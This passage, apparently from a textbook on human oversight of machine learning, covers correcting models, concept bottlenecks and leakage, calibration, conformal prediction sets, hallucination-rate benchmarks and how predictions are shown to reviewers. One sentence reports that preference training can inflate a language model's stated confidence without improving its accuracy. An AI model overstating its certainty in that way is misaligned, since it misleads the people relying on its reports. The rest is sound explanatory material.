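Each action improved the classifier about twice as much when people could correct words. But people who could only label messages labelled almost four times as many, and their classifiers performed better when the researchers retrained them on all the words. Word corrections are therefore most useful when there are few messages to label, for example in a new folder.

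The gain in understanding is harder to interpret. Participants had to explain the classifier's predictions for 12 short messages. The largest difference was on words with no obvious link to the topic, where the group with explanations averaged 6.8 points out of 8 and the other group 2.8. However, only the group with explanations had a list of important words in front of them during the test, which may account for some of the difference. Neither group understood the effect of folder size well. Even participants who had seen it on the screen averaged only 1.8 out of 8.

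### Correcting a concept

A person can also correct an intermediate step. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a model into two parts. The first, *g*, predicts concepts that people have named, such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space in a knee X-ray. The second, *f*, uses only those concepts to predict how severe the arthritis is:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

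If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she sets the bone spur's value in *ĉ* to zero, and *f* recalculates the severity at once. This corrects the prediction for that patient but does not retrain *g*.

On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the best concept models had a typical error of 0.42, slightly better than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the concept models' error to about 0.3. In a test on photographs of 200 bird species, the concept models misidentified 20% to 24% of the photographs and the ordinary network 17.5%. When the researchers changed the backgrounds that went with each species, the concept models did better, with errors of 48% to 50% compared with 63% for the ordinary network. A concept such as wing colour occurs in many species and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful as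 a shortcut for identifying it.

These corrections came from stored labels, not from radiologists or birdwatchers using the model. Developers also have to collect labels for every concept in the training data.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of concepts with a written caption, which a user can edit in plain language. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. The experimenters used the right answer to choose the concept, so the result shows that the classifier responds to edits, but not how much a user who doesn't know the answer could help. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives an example of removing a concept instead, where a sign reading "barbershop" misled the model and setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

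### When a concept carries hidden information

Suppose the value for "bone spur" should be 1 whenever a spur is present. A model trained mainly to predict severity might learn to output 0.80 for spurs in moderate cases and 0.95 for spurs in severe ones. The second part of the model can then predict severity from the exact number. A radiologist who correctly confirms a spur by setting the value to 1 would make a moderate case look severe.

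Researchers call this information leakage. When Koh and colleagues trained a model with too little weight on the concepts, replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error, which was likely an effect of leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats leakage as a general weakness of these models that makes them harder to interpret and correct. According to *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), leakage is more likely when the named concepts don't fully describe the task.

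Two remedies change how the model is trained. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits how much information the concept values can carry. With this limit, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises leakage directly in models that handle both images and text.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is useful, because a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs the information that the list leaves out. On this view, the extra information is harmless if it is separate from the part that a person edits. That is reasonable, but the paper also cites strong evidence that giving the information its own place in the model isn't enough under ordinary training. A developer can check whether the leakage is harmless by correcting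 concepts on test cases, both one at a time and all together, and seeing whether accuracy rises.

### Shortcuts that survive a correction

Models with corrected heat maps can have a problem similar to leakage, because the penalty of Ross and colleagues covers only very small changes to the marked pixels. For example, a model's score might jump from −5 to +5 as the background gets darker, and be flat on either side of the jump. If all the training images lie on the flat parts, the gradient and the penalty are both close to zero. Yet replacing a dark background with a light one would change the probability of disease from 99.3% to 0.7%.

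Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere within a range of changes to the marked inputs:

$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon} \left\| A \odot \nabla_x f(x + A \odot \xi) \right\|$$

The change ξ can be any size up to ε, and multiplying it by *A* confines it to the marked inputs. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so the researchers either search for bad cases or calculate an upper limit. They measured each model's accuracy on the group of examples it handled worst, which is where a shortcut lowers accuracy most.

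| Data | No correction | Penalty of Ross and colleagues | Best version of the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant images | 53% | 65% | 82% |
| Film reviews with a planted decoy | 0.1% | 65% | 83% |

The 65% result for plants varied widely between training runs. On images of skin lesions, the older penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 52% to 63% but lowered average accuracy from 82% to 73%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalty made the network less sensitive to everything, including the lesions. Their own method can work with marks on only 20% of the training examples, and they applied it to models as large as BERT, a 2018 language model that is very small by current standards.

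Heat maps can mislead even when nobody has trained against them. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows that a small change in an image can produce a large change in its map. In the sugar-beet study, the researchers also chose the penalty weight by looking at the maps, so the corrected network's tidy maps are weak evidence that it stopped using the shortcut. They applied the penalty to a late layer, where each unit combines information from a wide area, so a hot spot on the leaf could still contain information from the gel. Replacing the backgrounds is a better test, and it lowered the corrected network's score from 95% to between 82% and 87%. Either the network still used the gel to some extent or the editing itself made the images harder to classify.

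A correction also blocks only the shortcuts that somebody has noticed. Schramowski and colleagues sprayed the infected plants with spores, kept them in plastic bags at full humidity for two days, and left the control plants untreated. If the bags changed the leaves, the corrected network may partly recognise leaves that have been in a bag, and marking the background can't prevent that. Spraying the control plants with water and bagging them too would remove this shortcut from the data.

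### When people correct the wrong thing

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) asked 713 people to check the explanations of an image classifier that did not actually exist. Each photograph contained a blurred face and a box supposedly marking the area on which the classifier had based its prediction. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face, and the researchers measured how much of the face the box covered in the end.

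In the first experiment, 60% of the boxes began exactly on the face, and the others covered an eighth of it on average. Participants moved the misplaced boxes, raising their average coverage to 69%, but they also moved some of the correct ones, lowering that group's average to 80%. Average coverage across all boxes rose from 65% to 76%. If people's accuracy stayed the same, their feedback would do more harm than good once about three-quarters of the boxes were correct to begin with. This threshold would be higher for clear photographs, on which people did much better. Whether the errors came early or late in the session made little difference.

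As a model improves, developers should ask people to review fewer explanations and should have a second person confirm each change. Algorithms can also limit the damage from faulty feedback. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) describes an algorithm with a guaranteed limit on its number of mistakes. That limit depends on how often the teacher breaks the agreed rules.

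People are better at noticing a wrong reason when they already know the right one. Schramowski and colleagues told 106 people a simple rule for classifying patterns, then showed them a simulated model whose accuracy rose to 100%. People who saw correct explanations or none grew more confident that the model had learned the rule. Trust did not grow significantly among those whose explanations pointed to a wrong rule, even when the model got every answer right. The study did not test whether explanations improved anyone's decisions, and a biologist looking for invisible infections has no such rule to check explanations against.

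### Testing a reason by changing the input

The most direct test of a suspected reason is to change or remove that feature, leave everything else alone, and measure the prediction again. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that had trained on photographs of sheep with a planted red patch. Without the patch, it often classified sheep as cows. For the plant classifier, a thorough version of the test would be:

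1. Take labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Put each leaf on a background from the opposite class, such as a healthy leaf on gel from an infected plate, and count how many predictions change.
3. Repeat this with different backgrounds from the same class, to see how much the editing itself disturbs the model.
4. Keep the background and exchange the leaf for one from the opposite class. The prediction should now change.
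5. Run the same tests after the correction.

If swapping in backgrounds from the opposite class changes 45% of predictions and swapping in backgrounds from the same class changes 3%, the model depends heavily on the background. If the figures after correction are 4% and 3%, the correction has largely worked for that feature. The test also needs to swap the leaf, because a model that gives every image the same prediction would pass the background test perfectly.

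The test result depends on which background replaces the original. The uncorrected sugar-beet network scored 81% with one plain background and 50% with the other, so a tester who tried only the first would have badly underestimated the problem. Real backgrounds from the opposite class are a harder test and look more like the images the network trained on.

It is harder to change one feature of a text without changing others. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests reward models by having a language model rewrite a response without one suspected feature, such as its tone or length. The language model must start from the phrases that show the feature, keep unrelated content, avoid the opposite extreme, and return nothing if no controlled edit is possible. If a response scores lower without its confident tone, the reward model appears to reward confidence. A person should compare a sample of the pairs,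 because the rewriting may have removed a fact along with the tone.

The same test works on the reasons a language model writes for its own decisions. If its explanation for refusing a loan cites low income, a tester can raise the income in the application and leave the rest unchanged. If the model still refuses the loan, low income was not the reason, or not the only one.

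## Making the model report its uncertainty

A model that relies on the right features will still get some cases wrong. If it attaches a probability to each answer, a person can concentrate on the least certain ones, but the probabilities may be wrong too. A developer can test and partly correct them, or replace them with lists of possible answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate.

### Ambiguous cases and gaps in knowledge

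Kang and colleagues call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and aleatoric if it comes from ambiguous data. More training examples can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they won't make it clear whether a borderline sleep epoch is wake or N1.

The software that Kang and colleagues tested used only one channel of the recording, while the reference scores came from the full set of sensors. More measurements of the same epoch, such as eye movements or muscle tone, could settle some cases that look ambiguous on one channel.

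A prediction of 50% wake and 50% N1 could reflect either kind of uncertainty. One test is to have several experts label the uncertain examples independently. If the experts also disagree, the examples are probably ambiguous. Another test is to retrain the model on twice as many examples and see whether its predictions for the uncertain ones become more definite.

An ensemble, a group of separately trained models like those in query by committee, gives an estimate without new labels. The entropy of the models' average prediction measures the total uncertainty, and the average of their individual entropies measures the ambiguity. The difference measures how much they disagree:

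$$\text{disagreement} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of each model's } H$$

If one sleep model gives 95% to wake and 5% to N1, and another gives the reverse, their averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is only 0.29 bits. The other 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the models, which more labels could reduce. An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one model, and models trained on the same data can all be confidently wrong in the same way.

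### Testing whether 80% means 80%

To test calibration, a developer needs labelled examples that the model did not train on. She sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 56 | 56% | 4 points |
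| 80% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 700 | 602 | 86% | 9 points |

The model gave 80% confidence to 200 answers and got 140 of them right, so it is overconfident by 10 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a calibrated model's accuracy on 200 such answers would usually be within 6 points of 80%. With only 20 answers, the same gap would be weak evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated model would get 14 or fewer right about one time in five.

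Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the total number of answers and *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*. The example gives 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 9, or 8.7 points. The result depends partly on the choice of bins. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a wide bin, and a narrow bin may contain too few answers to measure accuracy well.

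A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If a model gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but nobody can tell from the confidence which fifth of the answers to check. The developer should also test whether right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

### Correcting overconfidence with one number

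Training can make neural networks overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the −ln *p* penalty by pushing the probabilities closer to 100%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that one image classifier's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for those images got worse.

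The simplest remedy they tested, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores *z* by a constant *T* before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the model's scores by a temperature *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer chooses the value that gives the lowest −ln *p* penalty on held-out examples. In the example of 1,000 questions, a temperature of 1.64 turns 60% into 56%, 80% into 70% and 95% into 86%, which almost exactly matches the accuracies. The model's answers don't change, because the highest score stays highest.

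On an image classification task with 100 categories, temperature scaling reduced a 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 parameters raised the error to 25.49% because it had too few held-out examples. This network is long out of date, but temperature scaling works on any model whose raw scores are available, and finding the temperature takes less than a second.

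A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about some kinds of cases and underconfident about others. Even perfect calibration leaves the user unsure about each answer. Zhang and Hußmann's *How to Manage Output Uncertainty* gives the example of a die, where a player can know the odds exactly and still not know the result of the next throw.

### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction returns a prediction set, a list of possible answers, instead of one answer with a probability. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. A sleep laboratory that wants its sets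 to contain the right stage 90% of the time could use it as follows:

1. Set aside 499 labelled examples that the model did not train on. The laboratory should take one random epoch from each of 499 patients, because epochs from the same night are too alike to count as separate evidence.
2. Give each example an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 450th as the threshold. The position comes from (499 + 1) × 0.9.
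4. For a new epoch, work out the score that each stage would have if it were the right answer, and return every stage that scores no worse than the threshold.

If the 450th score is 0.85, the set includes every stage with a probability of at least 15%:

| Wake | N1 | N2 | N3 | REM | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 93% | 3% | 1% | N2 |
| 46% | 41% | 8% | 1% | 4% | Wake, N1 |
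| 28% | 25% | 22% | 5% | 20% | Wake, N1, N2, REM |

If the new epoch comes from the same source as the 499 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined order. In 450 of those places it is no worse than the threshold, so the set contains the right stage with 90% probability. This is true even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the sets must then be larger.

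Conformal prediction can also give a range for a numerical prediction. If a model predicts how long a patient slept, the error score can be the size of the model's error divided by a rough estimate of its uncertainty, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions. If the 450th score is 1.8 and the spread for a new patient is 20 minutes, the range is the prediction plus or minus 36 minutes.

### What the guarantee covers

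In symbols, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 90\%$$

This probability, called coverage, is an average over new cases and over possible choices of held-out examples. The 90% guarantee holds if new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. It does not apply to each subgroup or patient separately, and Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee that in general.

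A laboratory has only one set of held-out examples, which may be slightly easier or harder than usual. With 499 examples, the actual coverage will usually be between 87% and 93%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000, which usually keeps it between 88% and 92%.

### Groups that the average hides

In an extreme example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. The prediction sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, so checking only that figure would not reveal the failure in group B.

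Confidence can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 200 answers, 160 about adults and 40 about children. Of these, 136 of the answers about adults (85%) and 24 of the answers about children (60%) are correct. Overall, 160 of the 200 answers (80%) are correct, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is 20 points too high for children.

Evaluations should measure calibration and coverage separately for each group that matters, and report the worst result as well as the average. Angelopoulos and Bates also suggest measuring coverage separately for each size of prediction set, which can reveal problems in groups that nobody specified in advance. Sets with a single answer deserve particular attention because people are likely to trust them most.

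A developer can fix a known gap by calculating a separate threshold for each group, but each group needs enough examples. A group that makes up 10% of the 499 examples has about 50, so its actual coverage could range from about 82% to 98%. If a group has fewer than nine examples, the method has to return every possible answer to keep its 90% guarantee.

She can also set a separate threshold for each possible answer. If N1 is rare and the model often misses it, a threshold based only on N1 epochs ensures that 90% of true N1 epochs have N1 in their set. She can also change the error score. The simple score gives the smallest sets on average, but for hard groups those sets tend to omit the correct answer too often. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this problem by adding answers, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold.

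### New cases that differ from the old ones

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction assume that new cases resemble the held-out examples, but new cases often differ. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration worsened on shifted data.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Half the held-out scans are of infants, but only 5% of the clinic's patients are infants. If the prediction sets contain the right answer for 98% of infants and 82% of adults, their coverage is 90% on the held-out scans but only about 83% in the clinic.

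If the developer knows how the mix has changed, she can reweight the held-out examples. Here each infant would count as 0.1 of an example and each adult as 1.9. This works only if the relationship between the scans and the diseases has stayed the same. If conditions are changing gradually in unknown ways, she can give more weight to recent examples, for instance by reducing the weight 1% for each step back in time. That leaves the equivalent of only about 200 equally weighted examples, however many she has, so the coverage becomes less certain.

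To detect a shift, people need to label a random sample of recent cases at regular intervals. If the sample has 200 cases and the prediction sets are meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, about 180 of the sets should contain it, and fewer than 170 would be a warning. A change in average confidence or set size can provide an earlier warning without labels. But steady confidence is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because a model can be just as confident when it is wrong.

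A model's reported confidence can be especially misleading on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained only on healthy and infected sugar-beet leaves has to divide 100% probability between those two labels, even if the photograph shows a tomato leaf. It may give one label 99%, and its prediction set may then contain only that wrong label. To test for this directly, developers can collect inputs outside the model's classes, such as photographs of other plants or recordings from detached sensors, and count how many get a confident answer.

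A developer can also add a filter that flags unusual inputs. She scores 499 ordinary inputs by how unusual they look, then flags any new input that scores above the 495th-lowest. On average, this flags only 1% of ordinary inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch tomato leaves. That depends on how well the score separates them from sugar-beet leaves, which she still needs to test on the collection of inputs that don't belong.

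### Sets too large to use

A set containing all five sleep stages always includes the correct one but gives the technologist no information. If the 450th error score were 0.97 instead of 0.85, any stage with a probability of at least 3% would be in the set, and most sets would be long. With 200 bird species instead of five stages, a set could contain dozens of names.

The test is to count the sets of each size. A large average size suggests that the model or the error score is poor. A mixture of small and large sets is a better sign, provided the large ones occur on hard cases, such as those on which experts disagree.

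A better model or a more informative score makes the sets smaller without weakening the guarantee. A lower target also shrinks them. For a target of 80%, the threshold would be the 400th score. Deleting unlikely answers by hand is a bad idea because the shortened sets lose the guarantee. Only experiments on people can show whether they make better decisions with a set than with a single answer.

### Confidence from language models

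Language models are harder to test because the same answer can take many forms. They write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for each one. Developers can estimate a model's uncertainty by using these probabilities, asking the model how confident it is, or repeating the question and seeing how often the answers agree.

| Measure | How to get it | Extra cost | Main weakness |
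|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Almost none, if the provider shows them | They depend on the wording as well as the meaning |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | A few more words | The percentage is more generated text and can be wrong |
| Agreement | Ask several times and group the answers by meaning | A full answer for each repeat | A mistake made every time looks like certainty |

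Token probabilities work best when the answer is a single word or letter. If a sentence has 20 tokens with a probability of 95% each, the whole sentence has a probability of only 36%. Much of the remaining 64% may belong to other sentences that express the same fact.

A developer can estimate a model's uncertainty, regardless of how the model words its answers, by asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agree. Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened, and it answers 1911 six times, 1912 three times and 1908 once. The agreement on 1911 is 60%. Longer answers are harder to compare, and deciding which ones mean the same thing may require a second language model. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, because a model that learned the wrong year may repeat it all ten times.

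The confidence a model states is the easiest measure of its uncertainty to obtain, but it is also the easiest to distort. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, training on their preferences can raise the model's stated confidence without making its answers more accurate.

The developer should choose among the three by testing them on her own questions, say 500 with known answers. For each measure, she can calculate how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. This result matters more than the calibration error before rescaling, because rescaling can correct percentages that are uniformly too high but can't make a measure better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

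### How often leading models guess

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models give a wrong answer when they should have declined. According to the methodology of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, the test has 3,000 factual questions with open answers. The company calls its measure the hallucination rate:

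$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly right answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 100 wrong and declines to answer 300, its rate is 100 out of the 400 it didn't get right, or 25%. The rates for leading models varied widely in October and November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the rates for OpenAI's models, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

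| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12% of all questions wrong and didn't fully answer about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

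A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. The small model LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest rates, 8%. Suppose a cautious model gets 40% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%. It gives wrong answers to about 2% of all questions but leaves more than half without a full answer. Whether that is better than Claude Fable 5.2's record depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and whether someone else can answer the questions the model declines.

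The figures also depend heavily on the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis measured rates of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, it removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised faulty ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate of 59% is therefore weak evidence that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's own figures were far lower. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's launch announcement first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI changed to 2% later the same day. The company also lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. A buyer would learn almost nothing about which model to choose by comparing one company's 2% with another tester's 51%.

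None of these rates shows how a model will behave with a particular hospital's records or a company's manuals. An organisation can test this by including questions that its documents don't answer and counting how often the model answers them anyway. It should also count how often the model declines questions that the documents do answer, since a model that declined every question would pass the first test.

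## Presenting predictions and large datasets to people

Even well-calibrated confidence helps little if a model produces more output than anyone can read. Sleep Revolution, a European research project, has 24 partners that each contribute about 60 sets of three-night recordings, according to *An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight*. Scoring these roughly 4,300 nights by hand, at two hours a night, would take one technologist more than four years of full-time work. Designers therefore have to decide which parts of the data people see, and then what the screen shows beside each part.

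### Ranking, grouping, summarising and flagging

Ranking orders items by score. A radiologist might first open the scans that a model rates most likely to show a bleed. She still sees every scan if she finishes the list, but if she stops halfway, the ranking acts as a filter, and she never sees the scans that the model scored too low.

Grouping similar items lets a person read a few from each group. She can easily miss a rare item in a large group, because she will probably read others instead.

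Summarising replaces the items with something shorter, such as a chart of the night's sleep stages or the number of minutes in each. How much detail the summary can leave out depends on the question. Kang and colleagues point out that telling sleep from wake may be enough to diagnose sleep apnoea, while diagnosing narcolepsy depends on reliably finding sleep onset and REM periods.

Flagging keeps everything in place and marks the parts that need attention, usually those with the lowest confidence.

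### Flagging doubtful sleep epochs

Eight hours of sleep contain 960 half-minute epochs. If the software flags the tenth with the least certain predictions, the technologist has 96 to review. The reviewer in the 2021 study by Kang and colleagues averaged about six seconds an epoch, so this would take around ten minutes. Flagging a fixed share makes the workload predictable, but the technologist reviews no more epochs from a restless night than from a quiet one of the same length. Kang and colleagues instead flagged every epoch with entropy above a fixed level, and review took 15 to 40 minutes a night.

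The software was simple by current standards and was trained on recordings from only 20 people. The reviewer could look at data from all the sensors and at the epochs before and after the doubtful one, but the review hardly changed average agreement with the reference scoring.

Newer programs are better at finding the doubtful epochs. Rusanen and colleagues trained theirs on 710 clinical recordings and compared its "grey areas" with the work of ten technologists from seven sleep centres, who had all scored the same 50 home recordings. They conclude that the grey areas can indicate where experts struggle to agree. However, all ten technologists had started by correcting the same automatic scoring, which may partly explain their agreement. Nobody in the study used the grey areas to review a recording.

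*Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026) found a strong linear relationship between the accuracy and confidence of U-Sleep, a widely tested scoring program. Confidence was also lower in epochs with brief arousals. Bechny, Monachino and colleagues (2024) used the same program in *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice* and report that a physician had to examine less than 29% of the uncertain epochs to bring kappa to 0.90.

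It is less clear whether review improves the scores, partly because experts differ. In *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*, a thorough review of the program's scores raised agreement with one expert from 79.6% to 82.2% but lowered agreement with a second to 78.4%. The review had mostly replaced the program's scores for ambiguous epochs with the first expert's preferences. To learn whether its corrections help, a clinic should compare the corrected scores with the majority view of several scorers, not with the scores of the person who made the corrections.

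Reviewers also need to be able to read the data. *Automated remote sleep monitoring needs uncertainty quantification* describes a program for wearable brain-wave sensors whose accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.2% when its developers took uncertainty into account. Review by sleep specialists was ineffective. The specialists had no specific training in scoring signals from wearable sensors, and the program interpreted those signals better than they did.

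### Checking the data that nobody flagged

Suppose the software scores 80% of the 960 epochs correctly, and half of the 96 flagged epochs are wrong.

| | Epochs | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 864 | 144 |
| Whole night | 960 | 192 |

If the technologist corrects every flagged error, accuracy rises to 85%. Three-quarters of the errors remain, and nothing on her screen points to them.

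Kang and colleagues had this problem too. On one recording, replacing the software's label with the reference label in every flagged epoch would have raised kappa only from 0.49 to 0.62, so many of the errors must have been in unflagged epochs. Of the unflagged epochs that were really N3, the deepest stage of sleep, the software labelled 34% as N2. That error makes patients appear to have had less deep sleep than they did, and reviewing only the flagged epochs would not reveal it.

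Language models have a similar weakness. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) reviews studies that used a model's confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones on factual questions. Typically, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. With separation that poor, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. If people reviewed the withheld answers, they would spend much of their time confirming that the model was right.

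The clinic can correct this by also reviewing a random sample of the unflagged epochs. Ten from each of 20 nights would add about 10% to the technologist's work. In the example, the software would have mislabeled about 33 of those 200 epochs, an error rate of 17%, plus or minus roughly 5 points. The margin is a little wider in practice because epochs from the same night resemble each other. The software should mix the sampled epochs with the flagged ones and hide its own answers for both, so that the technologist examines them equally carefully. If the errors are concentrated in one stage, the clinic can flag more epochs from that stage.

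The sample matters even more when a model filters documents. In the automated meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the screening agent discarded 13,092 of 15,495 records. If 1% of the discarded papers had been eligible, the analysis would have lost 131 papers, compared with the 420 it included. Even a random sample of 300 discarded records with no mistakes would not rule out an error rate of 1%.

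### Five ways to show one prediction

Once a person is looking at an item, the software can show its answer, its confidence, a prediction set, an explanation or the source evidence. The example in the table is an epoch that a model rates as 46% likely to be wake and 41% likely to be N1.

| Display | What the technologist sees | What she still can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Wake | How likely it is to be wrong |
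| Answer with confidence | Wake, 46% | Which other stage is likely |
| Prediction set | Wake or N1 | Which of the two is more likely |
| Explanation | Wake, because of the alpha waves in the first half | Whether that is a good reason |
| Source evidence | The signals for this epoch and its neighbours | Which stage the software would choose |

A screen can combine these displays, but each one added takes time to read. Designers need experiments to find out whether the addition improves decisions.

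### Confidence

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to judge from census data whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more. For each one, they gave their own answer, then chose between it and the model's. They gained five cents for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and found out after each case whether they had been right. Half saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10".

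Participants who saw the model's confidence chose its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every level. The display helped people decide when to rely on the model, but it did not make their final answers more accurate. People working alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. They were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them.

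Showing a model's confidence helps only if the person is more accurate than the model on its low-confidence cases. Suppose the model is right on 55% of these cases. If the person is right on 70%, relying on her judgement gains 15 right answers per hundred cases. If she is right on 52%, it loses three. A developer can measure people's accuracy before designing a display by asking them to answer a sample of these cases without help.

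### Prediction sets

Prediction sets are longer when the model is less certain. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from this. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 450 people for three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. A third of the participants had no help, a third always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw sets of varying length. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

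Participants were more accurate with the sets of varying size than with the lists of three on all three tasks. On emotions, they scored 59.1% with the varying sets and 55.4% with the lists of three. The improvement was largest when the set contained a single answer, because a list of three adds two distracting answers even when the model's confidence in one answer is very high. In a follow-up test with a less efficient method, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 emotions and participants' accuracy fell to 56.9%. Prediction sets did not consistently make people faster.

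The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, much more often than the people it was helping. It also beat them at classifying names, but not at recognising objects. People did better with the model's help than without it on all three tasks (augmentation), but they outperformed both the model alone and unaided people on only one (synergy).

The experiment also had no group that saw one answer with its probability, so it doesn't show that a set is better than a confidence score. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that it is unclear even in theory how a person should best use a set. With the 15% threshold from the earlier sleep example, an epoch with 46% for wake and 41% for N1 gets the set "wake or N1", and so does one with 80% for wake and 16% for N1. A technologist would want to treat these epochs differently, but the set hides the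 difference. With only five stages, showing the probabilities seems better. Sets make more sense when there are dozens of possible answers, such as bird species, and a full list of probabilities would be unreadable.

### Explanations

An explanation of a model's answer might let people spot bad reasoning and reject the answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 users. Participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The model's advice appeared alongside each item. The researchers chose items on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that a person and the model working together had a fair chance of beating either alone.

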